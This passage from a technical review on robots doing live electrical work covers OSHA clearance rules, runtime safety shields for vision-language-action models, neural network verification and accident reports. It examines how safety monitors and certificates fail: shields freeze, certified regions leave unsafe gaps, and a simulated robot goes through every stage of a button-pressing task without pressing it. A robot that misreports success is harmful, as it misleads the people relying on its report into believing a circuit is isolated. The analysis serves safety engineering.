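OSHA based the allowance on the time workers take to notice that they are too close, react and stop. The allowance also covers slips and errors such as misjudging the length of a metal object in the hand. OSHA chose 61 centimeters at distribution voltages partly because rubber gloves protect only the hands and arms, so the worker's face has to stay clear. A robot has no face to protect and can react in hundredths of a second, but it may fail to detect a conductor that any lineworker would see.

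A metal arm also reduces the air between conductors. If an arm 25 centimeters wide moves between two phases 60 centimeters apart, only 35 centimeters of air remain, however carefully the software centers the arm. For this reason, OSHA's standard table of phase-to-phase distances above 72.5 kilovolts applies only if no large conductive object is in the gap.

Contact with a live line can injure someone far from the robot's arm. A separate appendix to the utility rule, on protection from hazardous voltage differences, gives the example of a grounded crane touching a live line, which could expose anyone touching the crane to nearly the full fault voltage. A robot mounted on a truck could do the same to a worker standing beside the truck. If mechanical equipment could become live, the rule requires the employer to cover the line with insulation, insulate the machine, or protect employees by other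 means such as grounding and barricades.

Mechanical equipment must normally keep the same distance from live lines as a person. An employee other than the operator must watch that distance and give warnings, unless the employer can show that the operator judges it accurately. The insulated part of an aerial lift is exempt only if a qualified employee operates the lift from inside it. Read literally, the exemption doesn't cover a robot on an insulated boom whose operator stands on the ground. An employer might argue that such a robot is a live-line tool, like the insulated poles that lineworkers use. Fiberglass poles must withstand about 328,000 volts per meter for five minutes. A bare metal arm could not pass that test, though an insulating mount might.

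### A margin budget

A developer can replace the human allowance with a calculation of the robot's own errors. The shield should start to stop the arm at a distance of

D = d + p + m + vτ + v²/(2a)

from the conductor. Here d is the air gap, p is the error in the measured positions of the conductor, arm and tool, and m is how far the conductor might move. The arm approaches at speed v. The time τ covers the delay between taking an image and sending a command, plus the lag before the arm follows that command. The last term is the stopping distance at deceleration a.

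The table works this out for a 15-kilovolt line. Only the air gap comes from OSHA, and the other values are illustrative.

| Part of the budget | At 50 cm/s | At 10 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | 4.0 cm | 4.0 cm |
| Perception error | 3.0 cm | 3.0 cm |
| Conductor moving in the wind | 3.0 cm | 3.0 cm |
| Delay and tracking lag (0.1 s) | 5.0 cm | 1.0 cm |
| Stopping distance at 2 m/s² | 6.3 cm | 0.3 cm |
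| Total | 21.3 cm | 11.3 cm |

Both totals are far below the 65 centimeters required for a person, and slowing the arm nearly halves the total. But the utility rule doesn't let an employer substitute such a calculation for the required distance. The total also accounts only for the worst errors the developer has thought to measure. If the gripper holds a wire that sticks out 20 centimeters farther than the software assumes, the real gap is 1.3 centimeters when the faster arm starts to react. The arm needs 11.3 centimeters to react and stop, so the wire hits the conductor.

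The table adds the errors, which is the cautious approach. If two errors of 3 centimeters are random and independent, an engineer might combine them as √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 centimeters instead of 6. But 4.2 centimeters would be too low if the errors had a common cause, such as a badly calibrated camera that shifts every position in the same direction.

Having a person steer the arm does not necessarily correct perception errors. The shared-control robot described earlier, which averages the operator's target with one set by software, gave the software's target 70% of the weight in its field deployment. If the cameras misplace the target by 3 centimeters, the arm ends up 2.1 centimeters off even if the operator aims correctly. To cancel the error, the operator has to aim 7 centimeters off in the opposite direction.

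### Hazards that need two contacts

Live-line jobs usually require the robot to touch a conductor. If the robot is well insulated from the ground, it can touch one live conductor and carry very little current, because the current has no path onward. The robot completes a circuit if it also touches something at a different voltage, such as another phase, a grounded bracket or the opposite terminal of a battery.

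OSHA's rules for barehand work rely on the same principle. An insulated worker connects to the live conductor, then keeps the minimum distance from everything at a different voltage. The crew checks the insulation every day by holding the worker's bucket against a live source for at least three minutes. The leakage current may not exceed one microampere for each kilovolt between the line and ground.

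Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, studied how a shield should represent this kind of hazard. A metal object can short-circuit a charged battery by bridging its terminals. If d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the object to the two terminals and ρ is the shield's margin, the shield can reject a movement under one of two conditions:

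- Either terminal: d₁ ≤ ρ or d₂ ≤ ρ
- Both terminals: d₁ ≤ ρ and d₂ ≤ ρ

Suppose the terminals are 50 millimeters apart, the robot carries a 30-millimeter bar, and ρ is 20 millimeters. If the bar is centered on one terminal, it is 35 millimeters from the other. The "either" condition rejects this position, while the "both" condition allows it. If the bar is centered between the terminals, it is 10 millimeters from each, so the two conditions each reject it. The researchers also tried a combined condition that applies the "both" condition with one margin and the "either" condition with a smaller one.

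They tested the conditions in simulation with OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, without changing its parameters. The robot carried a grocery item, standing in for a metal part, past a battery with exposed terminals. With the terminals at bench height, the model carried the item safely above them, so the researchers raised the terminals into its path. They counted a run as hazardous if the item came within 20 millimeters of both terminals. Each main comparison used 192 matched episodes, in which every version of the shield faced the same starting conditions. Without a shield, the robot completed 44.8% of its tasks, and 26.9% of runs were hazardous.

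With a 5-millimeter margin, the "either" condition seemed much safer. It left 8.0% of runs hazardous, compared with 31.2% for "both", which was no better than having no shield. But the difference disappeared when the researchers tuned each margin separately:

| Condition and margin | Tasks completed | Hazardous runs |
|---|---|---|
| Either terminal, 10 mm | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Both terminals, 20 mm | 42.7% | 1.6% |
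| Composite, 20 mm and 10 mm | 43.2% | 1.0% |

The conditions perform alike because an object must approach one terminal before it can be close to both, so an "either" condition with a large enough margin flags the same runs as a "both" condition.

This may not hold for a job that requires the robot to work close to one terminal. In a separate check with the battery on the bench, Cao and colleagues calculated how often each condition would have rejected the model's actions at a 40-millimeter margin. The figure was 41.9% of steps for the "either" condition and 3.7% for "both". A robot that has to clamp onto a terminal can't use the "either" condition unless the engineer exempts that terminal. The "both" condition needs no exemption, because once the clamp touches the first terminal, d₁ is zero and the condition becomes d₂ ≤ ρ. The shield then only keeps the clamp away from the second terminal.

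A touch sensor is a poor substitute for measuring distance. In the bench tests, two-thirds of the hazardous events involved no contact, and a shield that reacted only to contact did not reduce their number.

### Retreating or holding still

Cao and colleagues then kept the condition and margin fixed and changed the fallback action. The table gives the results for the "both" condition at 20 millimeters. The last column is the intervention rate, the share of control steps in which the shield rejected the model's action.

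| Fallback action | Tasks completed | Hazardous runs | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 44.8% | 26.9% | none |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Nearest permitted movement | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| First permitted movement from a list | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding still reduced the completion rate by 28 percentage points compared with retreating, and by about 30 points under the other two conditions. It did not make the robot safer. The intervention rate suggests that the arm often got stuck. If the arm doesn't move, the model receives nearly the same image and repeats the rejected command.

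A control barrier function shield responds with the nearest permitted movement. In this test, that response left nearly nine times as many hazardous runs as retreating did. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the object staying near the boundary, whereas a retreat moves it away.

The comparison may be unfair to the barrier method, though, because the margins were chosen with retreat as the fallback. In the "both" condition, the margin was 20 millimeters, the same distance at which a run counted as hazardous, so an object held at the boundary had no room for error. A larger margin might have helped the barrier method. The study had already shown that comparing conditions at a single fixed margin can be misleading, and the same could be true of comparing fallbacks.

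How much holding still hurts performance also depends on how often the shield intervenes. In a test with a different trained model carrying a bowl, the shield intervened in only 3.7% of steps when it used holding. Holding and retreating each completed 56.2% of tasks under the "either" condition, but 9.4% of runs were hazardous with holding and 6.2% with retreating. Every completion and hazard rate in that test is a multiple of 1/32, as it would be if all six runs of 32 episodes had produced identical results, so the test may be weaker evidence than 192 distinct episodes would be. When the battery's position was varied at random, retreating completed 70.3% of tasks and holding completed 54.2%.

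Retreating is harder when live parts are on several sides, because moving away from one can bring the arm closer to another. With three batteries in the workspace, a shield using the "either" condition and retreat still reduced hazardous runs from 7.3% to 1.0%, and the robot completed about as many tasks as without it. A crowded switchgear cabinet leaves less space to retreat into than that workspace.

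The rates count close approaches, not short circuits, because the simulator did not model electricity. Air withstands roughly 3 kilovolts per millimeter under ideal conditions, so a battery of a few hundred volts would not spark across 20 millimeters. But a rate of 1.6% means about one close approach in 64 jobs, which would be far too many at a voltage that could spark across that distance.

### Errors in position and size

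In the tests so far, the shield had the exact position of everything. Cao and colleagues next added a random error to its distances that stayed the same throughout each run, as a calibration error would. The results below are for the "either" condition with a 10-millimeter margin and retreat. The error sizes are standard deviations, so some runs had errors larger than the size listed.

| Error given to the shield | Tasks completed | Hazardous runs |
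|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Terminal positions, 5 mm | 45.8% | 3.6% |
| Terminal positions, 10 mm | 42.7% | 7.3% |
| Terminal positions, 20 mm | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| Size of the carried object, 10 mm | 41.1% | 12.0% |

The shield remained useful even when the typical position error was twice its margin. A 10-millimeter error in the object's size did more harm than a 20-millimeter error in the terminals' positions. The two terminals' position errors were independent, so the robot could overestimate one distance while underestimating the other, but if it underestimates the object's size, it overestimates both distances.

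For live-line work, this suggests measuring the tool and whatever the gripper holds after every grasp, since a wire can slip or bend. The test did not cover terminals that the robot fails to detect. No margin helps with these, because the shield has no position to measure from.

### A humanoid at two switches

In their humanoid study, Liu and colleagues tested a shield on physical electrical equipment. A Unitree G1 robot stood in front of two safety switches mounted side by side on a wall. A person controlled the robot's arms through a headset, and the switches were not energized, so the experiment is evidence about a shield correcting a human operator, not about learned behavior or live work.

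Before each set of attempts, the robot's head camera recorded the scene. Software fitted boxes around the switch the robot was not supposed to touch and around two areas of wall. It put no box around the target switch, so the tool could reach it. A control barrier function kept the tool at least 5 centimeters from the boxes. If the operator kept pushing at that boundary, the arm returned to its starting position and waited for the operator to restart it.

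The robot operated the target switch in 10 of 12 attempts. Both failures came after the operator changed the target to the other switch, which the tool could not reach from where the robot stood. In every attempt, the operator also deliberately moved the tool toward the wrong switch. The robot never operated the wrong switch, but 12 attempts are too few to show that such errors would be rare. The arm returned to its starting position automatically in 11 of the 12 attempts.

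In the remaining attempt, the arm froze for 61 seconds. The tool had moved past the edge of the wrong switch's box, where the software could no longer calculate a valid direction away from it, so the software held the arm still. Because the arm didn't move, the calculation kept failing, for more than 3,000 control cycles. The hold had no time limit and ended only when the operator ordered the arm back. Another hold lasted nearly 9 seconds, but 148 of the 158 holds lasted no more than two cycles, or about 0.04 seconds. In a large fleet without an operator for each robot, a hold like the longest one could leave an arm beside live equipment until someone noticed.

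Retreating didn't always move the arm out of danger. At one standing position the team tried, the arm's starting point was 4.92 centimeters from the wrong switch's box, already inside the 5-centimeter boundary, so retreating to it didn't help. When the team moved the robot back by about 19 centimeters, the retreat worked again, but the robot could no longer reach one of the switches. The robot's planned position therefore has to let it both do the job and retreat safely.

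The study measured one part of the margin budget well, the tracking lag. The commanded position never came closer than 50.00 millimeters to the box, and the joint sensors recorded a minimum of 49.04, so lag used less than 1 millimeter of the margin. Both distances are to the box in the robot's model, however, so they do not show how accurately the box matched the real switch. The control loop also overran its 20-millisecond schedule 461 times. The longest cycle took 37 milliseconds, long enough for an arm moving at 50 centimeters per second to travel 1.8 centimeters.

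Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the robot pressed a button with one finger. It completed all nine runs safely with the full shield and five of nine without it. The researchers designed two of the three command sequences to provoke mistakes, so five of nine isn't an ordinary operator's success rate. A weaker shield let any part of the hand touch the target, and only six runs were safe. In the other three, the middle finger pressed on the guard around the button with 8 to 9 newtons. The physical robot's shield was loose in the same way, because it ignored the whole target switch.

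### What nobody has tested with the power on

Liu and colleagues could not observe what happens electrically when the robot opens or closes a switch. Their shield does not protect against an arc inside the target switch, because it deliberately lets the tool touch that switch. A closed door may not contain the arc either. Doors have blown open many times in laboratory tests, according to a first-hand account from Brainfiller. Employers still have to keep people far enough away or give them suitable protective equipment.

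**Interference and damage.** The electromagnetic field near live equipment could disturb the robot's cameras, joint sensors or computers. The shield relies on the same sensors as the rest of the robot, so a single disturbance could both cause the policy to make mistakes and stop the shield from catching them. An arc could also destroy the electronics. Liu and colleagues note that a failed robot can become a hazard near electrical equipment. For example, an arm that loses power might sag onto a conductor. Liu and colleagues recommend insulated tools, arc-rated covers, enough distance and tests of electromagnetic compatibility, but have not yet tried these measures.

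If a shield interrupts the robot while it is moving a switch handle, the usual fallbacks of holding still or letting go and retreating may both leave the switch's contacts partly open, and an arc can persist between them. For some switches, the safest action may be to finish the movement. The shield would need to track how far the handle has moved and have a set point after which the robot should not stop.

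The robot must also check that it has operated the switch. In one of the simulated runs, the control panel had turned by 5° since the robot mapped it, and the robot went through every stage of the task without pressing the button. If a robot made that mistake with a disconnect switch and reported success, the circuit would still be live. This is another reason not to accept the robot's report as proof of isolation. A voltage test should reveal the error before anyone touches the conductors.

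Published accounts contain very little failure data from energized lines, which would help to settle these questions. *Teleoperated Live-Line Distribution Working Robot Based on Human-Robot Shared Control* reports field work with a robot on a live 10-kilovolt line. Its abstract calls the work successful but doesn't give the number of attempts or near misses. The paper also reports a laboratory test of the robot's protection against sudden operator movements. If the operator's hand moves faster than 30 centimeters per second, the arm freezes until the hand returns to within 2 centimeters of the frozen position. In a sample recording, the software caught both of the operator's deliberate jerks within 0.02 seconds and raised no false alarms in 13 seconds of normal movement.

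This would not stop an operator who drifts slowly toward a second phase. Freezing the arm is also not necessarily safe outdoors, because wind can move the wires by centimeters and bring them closer to an arm stopped between two phases.

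## What can be proved about a learned policy before it is deployed?

Current tools can prove that a small neural network produces no forbidden output for any input in a stated range, but they cannot do this for a whole vision-language-action model. Designers can instead have a large network interpret the scene and a small one choose the action, then verify only the small one. In tests on navigation robots, 79–99% of the small network's input range passed such a check, but the check was statistical and covered only rules about simple sensor readings.

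### What a verifier tries to show

A neural network verifier takes a network N, a set X of inputs and a set S of forbidden outputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines its task as showing that N(x) lies outside S for every x in X. For a mobile robot, X might contain all sensor readings with an obstacle less than 20 centimeters ahead, and S the command to move forward.

Testing cannot prove that a policy is safe for every input in X, because X contains infinitely many inputs. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports on five simulated navigation policies that had no collisions in 100 random trials. A verifier then found inputs for which each policy would hit a wall. The researchers had trained more than 250 policies on the task, and none was safe over the whole input range.

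A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample (an input that produces a forbidden output) or no answer. It is "sound" if everything it reports as proved is true, and "complete" if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Tools for large networks are usually sound but incomplete.

### Bounds and branches

Suppose a network sets an arm's speed y, in centimeters per second, from its sideways position x, which runs from −1 at the left edge of the workspace to 1 at the right. The network has two hidden neurons and one output:

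h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = 8h₁ + 6h₂

The requirement is that the speed y never exceeds 10. Bound propagation carries the range of the input through the network, one layer at a time. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 14, which doesn't prove the requirement. No input produces a speed of 14, because the arm would have to be at both edges at once. The calculation includes this impossible case because it treats the ranges of h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on x.

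Branch-and-bound restores the connection between h₁ and h₂ by splitting the problem on the sign of x. If x is positive or zero, h₂ is zero and y is at most 8. If x is negative, h₁ is zero and y is at most 6. In both cases y stays below the limit of 10, so the proof is complete. If the limit were 7, the tool would find a counterexample at x = 1, where the speed y is 8.

Tighter bounds can make a split unnecessary. Over this range, h₁ is never more than (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is never more than (1 − x)/2. Substituting these gives y ≤ x + 7, which is at most 8. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds like these with branching. Deep networks need both because the bounds lose precision at every layer, and branching can produce too many cases. In the worst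 case, each uncertain neuron doubles the number of cases, so 64 neurons could produce about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cases.

### Why no known method is always fast

Verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete, so it is as hard as a large family of problems for which no one knows a method that is fast in every case. One of these, 3-SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c".

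A network can represent the puzzle. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the example clause, "a or b or not c", the neuron max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network has one such neuron for each clause, and their sum is zero only when every clause is true. Two more neurons per variable rule out in-between values such as 0.5, because max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them. If the forbidden output is the one that occurs only when every clause is true and every input is 0 or 1, the network is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every puzzle quickly.

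This describes the worst case. The competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

### How large a network can be

The results from the 2026 competition give a better idea of what is practical. The table shows how many properties α,β-CROWN proved or refuted.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
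| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Image classifiers, camera moves slightly | 466,000–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The main part of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model (VLA), has about 256 million parameters, less than twice as many as VGG-16. Larger VLAs have billions. Comparing SmolVLA with VGG-16 by size understates how much harder it would be to verify, because some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change and VLAs are built from transformers, which are harder to bound. SmolVLA's main part is over 3,000 times as large as the transformers in the table, on which the winning tool left 77 of 200 properties undecided.

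Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. That result needs checking. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed this benchmark, had removed most properties with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. Work on verifying language models is at a similarly early stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), but only for the attention calculations in its first two layers and on five samples of text.

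The input range is as much of an obstacle as the size. The camera benchmark covers movements of about a hundredth of a millimeter, far less than the vibration of a working arm, and nobody can write "every image of a live terminal" as a range of pixel values. Written instructions are also hard to cover because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length (*From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, 2026), so a tool cannot check them one by one.

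One benchmark avoids pixel inputs for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. Its designers put an image-generating network in front of the controller, so the combined network takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variations in the scene. Nine tools settled all 60 properties. However, the proofs cover only images the generator can produce, and a real camera may record others.

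Verifiers have bugs too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers, and the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had an AI model write the code over two months. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions could require tools to output proofs that can be checked. An employer who relies on a verifier for robots working near live equipment would have good reason to want such proofs too.

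### One output or the whole loop

A proof about a network's output doesn't by itself show that the robot is safe. The example network never commands more than 8 centimeters per second, but at that speed an arm 7 centimeters from a forbidden zone can enter it in less than a second. To prove that the arm stays out, a tool must also model how each command moves the arm and how the arm's new position affects the next command. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls a network combined with the system it controls a neural network control system. These systems have their own category in a separate annual competition.

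Reachability analysis computes every position the robot could occupy after one step, then after two, and so on. Small errors in this calculation can build up quickly. Suppose a policy slows the arm as it approaches a forbidden zone, moving it at 7 centimeters per second when it is 7 centimeters away, 6 when it is 6 away, and so on. With ten steps a second, each step leaves 90% of the distance, so the arm never reaches the zone. If the sensors show only that the starting distance is between 6.9 and 7.1 centimeters, the true range of possible distances narrows by a tenth at each step. But a tool that stores distance and speed as separate ranges must combine the shortest distance with the highest speed, so its range widens by a tenth instead. After 22 steps, that range includes positions inside the zone. Tools such as CORA reduce this error by using shapes called zonotopes, which record how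 the quantities depend on one another.

The other main approach is to find a certificate, a function h much like the barrier function in a shield. The verifier has to prove two things for every state:

- If h is zero or more, the robot is breaking no rule.
- If h is zero or more, the policy's next action leads to a state where h is still zero or more.

If both conditions hold, a robot that starts with h at zero or above stays safe indefinitely. In the competition's certificate benchmark, the designers merged the policy, the model of motion and the certificate into one network so that an ordinary verifier could check both conditions. The systems had two to six state variables, while an arm with seven joints has 14, counting only each joint's position and speed.

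These proofs apply to a model of the robot and its surroundings rather than to the physical robot. For another benchmark, on the stability of a quadrotor, the designers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them. A proof about an arm near a power line would likewise need a model of how the wire moves in the wind, and would no longer hold if the wire moved farther than the model allows.

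### FEARL

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents a design called FEARL that leaves its large controller unverified. The controller receives the camera image and the instruction, and outputs a short list of numbers, z, each between −1 and 1. A small safety module receives z and a few sensor readings, s, and chooses the action. The module has two layers of 32 neurons and a few thousand parameters.

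Each safety rule specifies a range of sensor readings and the actions the module must not choose within that range, whatever the value of z. If a rule holds for every z, the module will not break that rule even if the controller misreads the image or the instruction.

The indoor robot, for example, takes 11 laser distance readings across the 180° in front of it, and can turn left, turn right or move forward. One of its five rules forbids moving forward when the three middle readings are all below 20 centimeters.

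Before deployment, a tool divides the module's input range into certified and uncertified regions. While the robot runs, if an input falls in a certified region, the resulting action goes directly to the motors. Otherwise, a shield checks the action and replaces any that breaks a rule.

Corsi and colleagues tested the design in simulation on a simple two-dimensional task, a wheeled indoor robot with two controllers, and a four-legged outdoor robot. "Violations" is the percentage of runs with a collision or broken rule, and "replaced" is the share of actions the shield changed.

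| Task | Certified volume | Success, no shield | Violations, no shield | Success, shield | Violations, shield | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | 99.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% | 1.3% | 71.3% | 0.0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% | 2.7% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% | 1.6% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.74% |

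The shield eliminated violations in every task, but the SmolVLA version's success rate fell by 12 percentage points. Although the SmolVLA version had a larger certified volume than the custom controller, the shield replaced about nine times as many of its actions. Certified volume therefore does not reliably predict how much a shield will interfere, which also depends on where the robot spends its time.

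The team then ran a version of the indoor policy on a real robot in a 2.5 by 1.8 meter area. The tool had certified 77.1% of that module's input range. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. Without the shield, it succeeded just as often but collided in 27.8% of runs, or 5 out of 18. If the shield made no difference and each group had 18 runs, all five collisions would fall in the unshielded group only about 2% of the time. The shield intervened in 7.8% of steps, about seven times the highest rate in simulation.

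### How strong the certificate is

FEARL's certificate comes from an extended version of ε-ProVe, a tool that Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, introduced. It works by sampling:

1. The tool picks random inputs from a region, 3,500 in FEARL's simulated tests.
2. If all of them produce safe outputs, it certifies the region.
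3. If all are unsafe, it marks the region as unsafe.
4. If the results are mixed, it splits the region in half and repeats the process, up to a set number of splits.

If more than 0.5% of a region were unsafe, the chance that 3,500 random samples would all be safe would be less than 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 40 million. Sampling is also faster than exact counting. For one small network, Marzari and colleagues' tool took 0.4 seconds to identify 78.5% of the input range as safe, while an exact count took almost four hours and gave 79.1%.

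But the certificate still allows up to 0.5% of the certified volume to be unsafe, and the shield is off there. Corsi and colleagues prove a limit on how often this can matter:

violation rate ≤ ρ × d × V

Here ρ is the permitted error of 0.005, V is the certified share of the input range, and d measures how concentrated the robot's time is. If the robot visits all inputs equally, d is 1. For the indoor robot with the custom controller, the limit on violations is then 0.005 × 0.789, or 0.4% of steps, which is about two in a 500-step run. If the robot spends its time evenly across only 1% of the input range, d is 100 and the limit rises to 39%. If it uses only 0.1% of the range, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A maintenance robot that repeatedly reaches into the same kind of cabinet would have this problem.

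FEARL's own indoor robot may be too. In the custom version, three of the numbers in z only indicate which of three targets to approach, so the robot uses only three of their infinitely many possible combinations. Those three combinations have zero volume, which makes d infinite.

Volume is also a weak measure of danger. Each laser reading runs from 0 to 3 meters, so the three middle readings are all below 20 centimeters in only (0.2/3)³, or 0.03%, of the input volume, which is much less than the permitted error. If the error applies to the whole input range, as the paper's definitions imply, a module could in principle drive into every obstacle directly ahead and still keep its certificate. The problem would be smaller if the tool checked each rule only on the readings that the rule covers.

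The certificate for the real robot is weaker still. The team used 100 samples per region and reports 97.6% confidence with the same 0.5% error. By Marzari and colleagues' formula, 100 samples give only 39% confidence (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) for a single region, and 97.6% would take 744 samples. The extended tool may calculate confidence differently.

An exact verifier would fix most of this, because with ρ at zero the limit is zero no matter where the robot spends its time. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the earlier method on which FEARL builds, included an exact check for one of its two tasks. After sampling, an exact tool called Marabou rechecked the regions that seemed safe, taking between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy. Corsi and colleagues do not report an exact check for FEARL. One is plausible because the module is smaller than the aircraft networks, for which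 three competition tools settled every property with a time limit of 116 seconds each, although those networks have only five inputs.

### What the rules leave out

Even an exact proof would be limited by the quality of the rules and the sensors. FEARL's rules restrict one action at a time, so proving that a policy follows them doesn't prove the whole loop safe. Taken literally, the rule about moving forward applies only if all three middle readings are short, so a thin post that shortens just one of them would not trigger it. The readings are also 18° apart, which leaves gaps of about 6 centimeters at a distance of 20 centimeters, and a wire could fit between them. When the real robot's laser gets no valid reading in some direction, the software enters 3 meters, as if the way were clear. Shiny wires, which spoil depth measurements for live-line robots, could cause this error.

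The rules can also conflict. If the readings on the far left and far right are all below 20 centimeters, the rules forbid turning left, turning right, and moving forward. The indoor robot has no command to stop or reverse, so the shield has no permitted action left.

Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover hazards a robot must recognize from an image, such as a glass too near the edge of a table. The method could cover some lockout rules, though. The module could receive the arm's distance from a conductor and the lockout checker's record of a valid voltage test. A rule could then forbid any movement toward the conductor when the arm is close and the voltage test is missing or has lapsed. The published experiments involve robots that choose among three or four movements, and an arm with seven joints would be a much harder case.

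### Does a partial proof help?

Supporters of verification can reply that testing has worse gaps. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) argues that testing and simulation are not enough on their own to certify autonomous robots. The five policies that passed 100 trials despite having unsafe inputs support this argument.

A partial proof also reduces what remains to be tested. If a verifier had exactly proved 78.9% of the input range safe, developers could draw all their random tests from the other 21.1% and find violations 4.7 times as fast. Because the proof covers every z, they would not need to repeat those tests for different images and instructions. They could also train the module on the verifier's counterexamples. These benefits apply only to failures in which the module breaks a written rule despite correct readings.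 Sensor faults, missing rules and shield failures would need as much testing as before.

Using the certificate to switch off the shield is harder to justify. In one benchmark from the 2024 work, checking every action made the policy 31 to 40 times slower, and checking only outside the certified regions reduced the slowdown to 13 to 22 times. That saving matters when the shield must evaluate a thousand formulas. FEARL's indoor rules only compare a few distances with 20 centimeters, which takes a computer almost no time. Near live equipment, a developer with rules that simple should check every action and use the certificate to decide where to test.

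## What happens when the site is not what the robot expects?

A learned policy can keep moving after its camera has failed, and in simulated tests it often moved faster and pushed harder than normal. Monitors can detect many failing runs, but their false-alarm limits hold only at sites like those where engineers calibrated them. Some of the most dangerous surprises may not change the camera image. A second electrical supply, for example, may show up only when the conductors are tested. After an alarm, the safest response depends on what the robot is holding and how much of the job it has done.

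### Surprises in accident reports

The US Department of Energy publishes accounts of electrical work that went wrong at its laboratories and nuclear sites. The workers were human, so the accounts are evidence about the sites but not about robots.

In November 2013, a crew at the Hanford nuclear site locked out a heating unit at what appeared to be its only disconnect switch. According to an account circulated by Jefferson Lab, they relied on a checklist of eight criteria and didn't test the parts inside the cabinet. A second power source exposed a worker to 480 volts. The checklist resembles OSHA's eight conditions for skipping a written procedure, and nobody had verified that the unit met the condition requiring a single energy source.

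Drawings and labels can be wrong too. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Discovery of an Unexpected Energy Source after Replacement of a Circuit Relay* (2014) warns that circuits in the field may not match their drawings. The Department of Energy's *Electrical Safety Report* (2011) describes a control drawing that did not show a live source. The department's *ORPS Operating Experience Report* (2007) lists a mislabeled breaker that led a subcontractor to energize an unconnected power line.

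In 2017, two workers at Argonne National Laboratory finished testing a capacitor and believed it was safe. When one of them attached a grounding clip, the stored energy caused an arc flash that burned him (Department of Energy, 2018). The capacitor was rated at 305 microfarads and 10 kilovolts, so it would store about 15,000 joules (½CV²) at full charge.

A switch's handle can also indicate the wrong state. MSHA's *August 7, 2019 Fatality* describes an electrician who was adjusting the linkage between a panel's disconnect lever and its internal parts when he touched a 4,160-volt circuit and died. If such a linkage is worn or badly adjusted, the lever can point to "off" while the contacts stay closed, and a robot's camera outside the panel would show only the lever.

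The Department of Energy (2020) counted 163 electrical-hazard events at its sites in 11 months, but we cannot calculate a rate without the number of jobs. Wrong drawings may cause only a small share of such events. Of 12 lockout events the Department of Energy (2009) reviewed, seven involved workers not following the procedure, four poor planning and one inadequate drawings. A lockout checker could prevent many failures to follow the procedure, but it would not correct a wrong drawing.

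Other surprises are physical, such as a corroded screw, a shifted panel, water, poor light or a person walking in. People near robots are at particular risk from movements they don't expect. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that attributed more than 60% of 303 human–robot incidents to unexpected activation.

| Surprise | Does the camera image change? | What could reveal it |
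|---|---|---|
| Supply missing from the drawing | No | Voltage test at every conductor |
| Wrong label on a breaker | No | Voltage test after opening the breaker |
| Charged capacitor | No | Voltage test at its terminals |
| Corroded screw | Perhaps slightly | Force or torque above a set limit |
| Panel that has moved | Yes | New measurement before contact |
| Water in the cabinet | Sometimes | Moisture sensor, or inspection by a person |
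| Poor light | Yes | Check of image brightness |
| Person walking in | Only if in view | Scanner covering the whole work area |

In the first three cases, a monitor that works from camera images has nothing to detect.

### When a camera goes dark or freezes

Suh and colleagues studied what two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T, do when one of their two cameras fails. The scene camera shows the whole workspace, and the wrist camera shows the area around the gripper. In a "blackout", the model receives a black image. In a "freeze", it keeps receiving the last image from before the fault, as it might after a communication failure.

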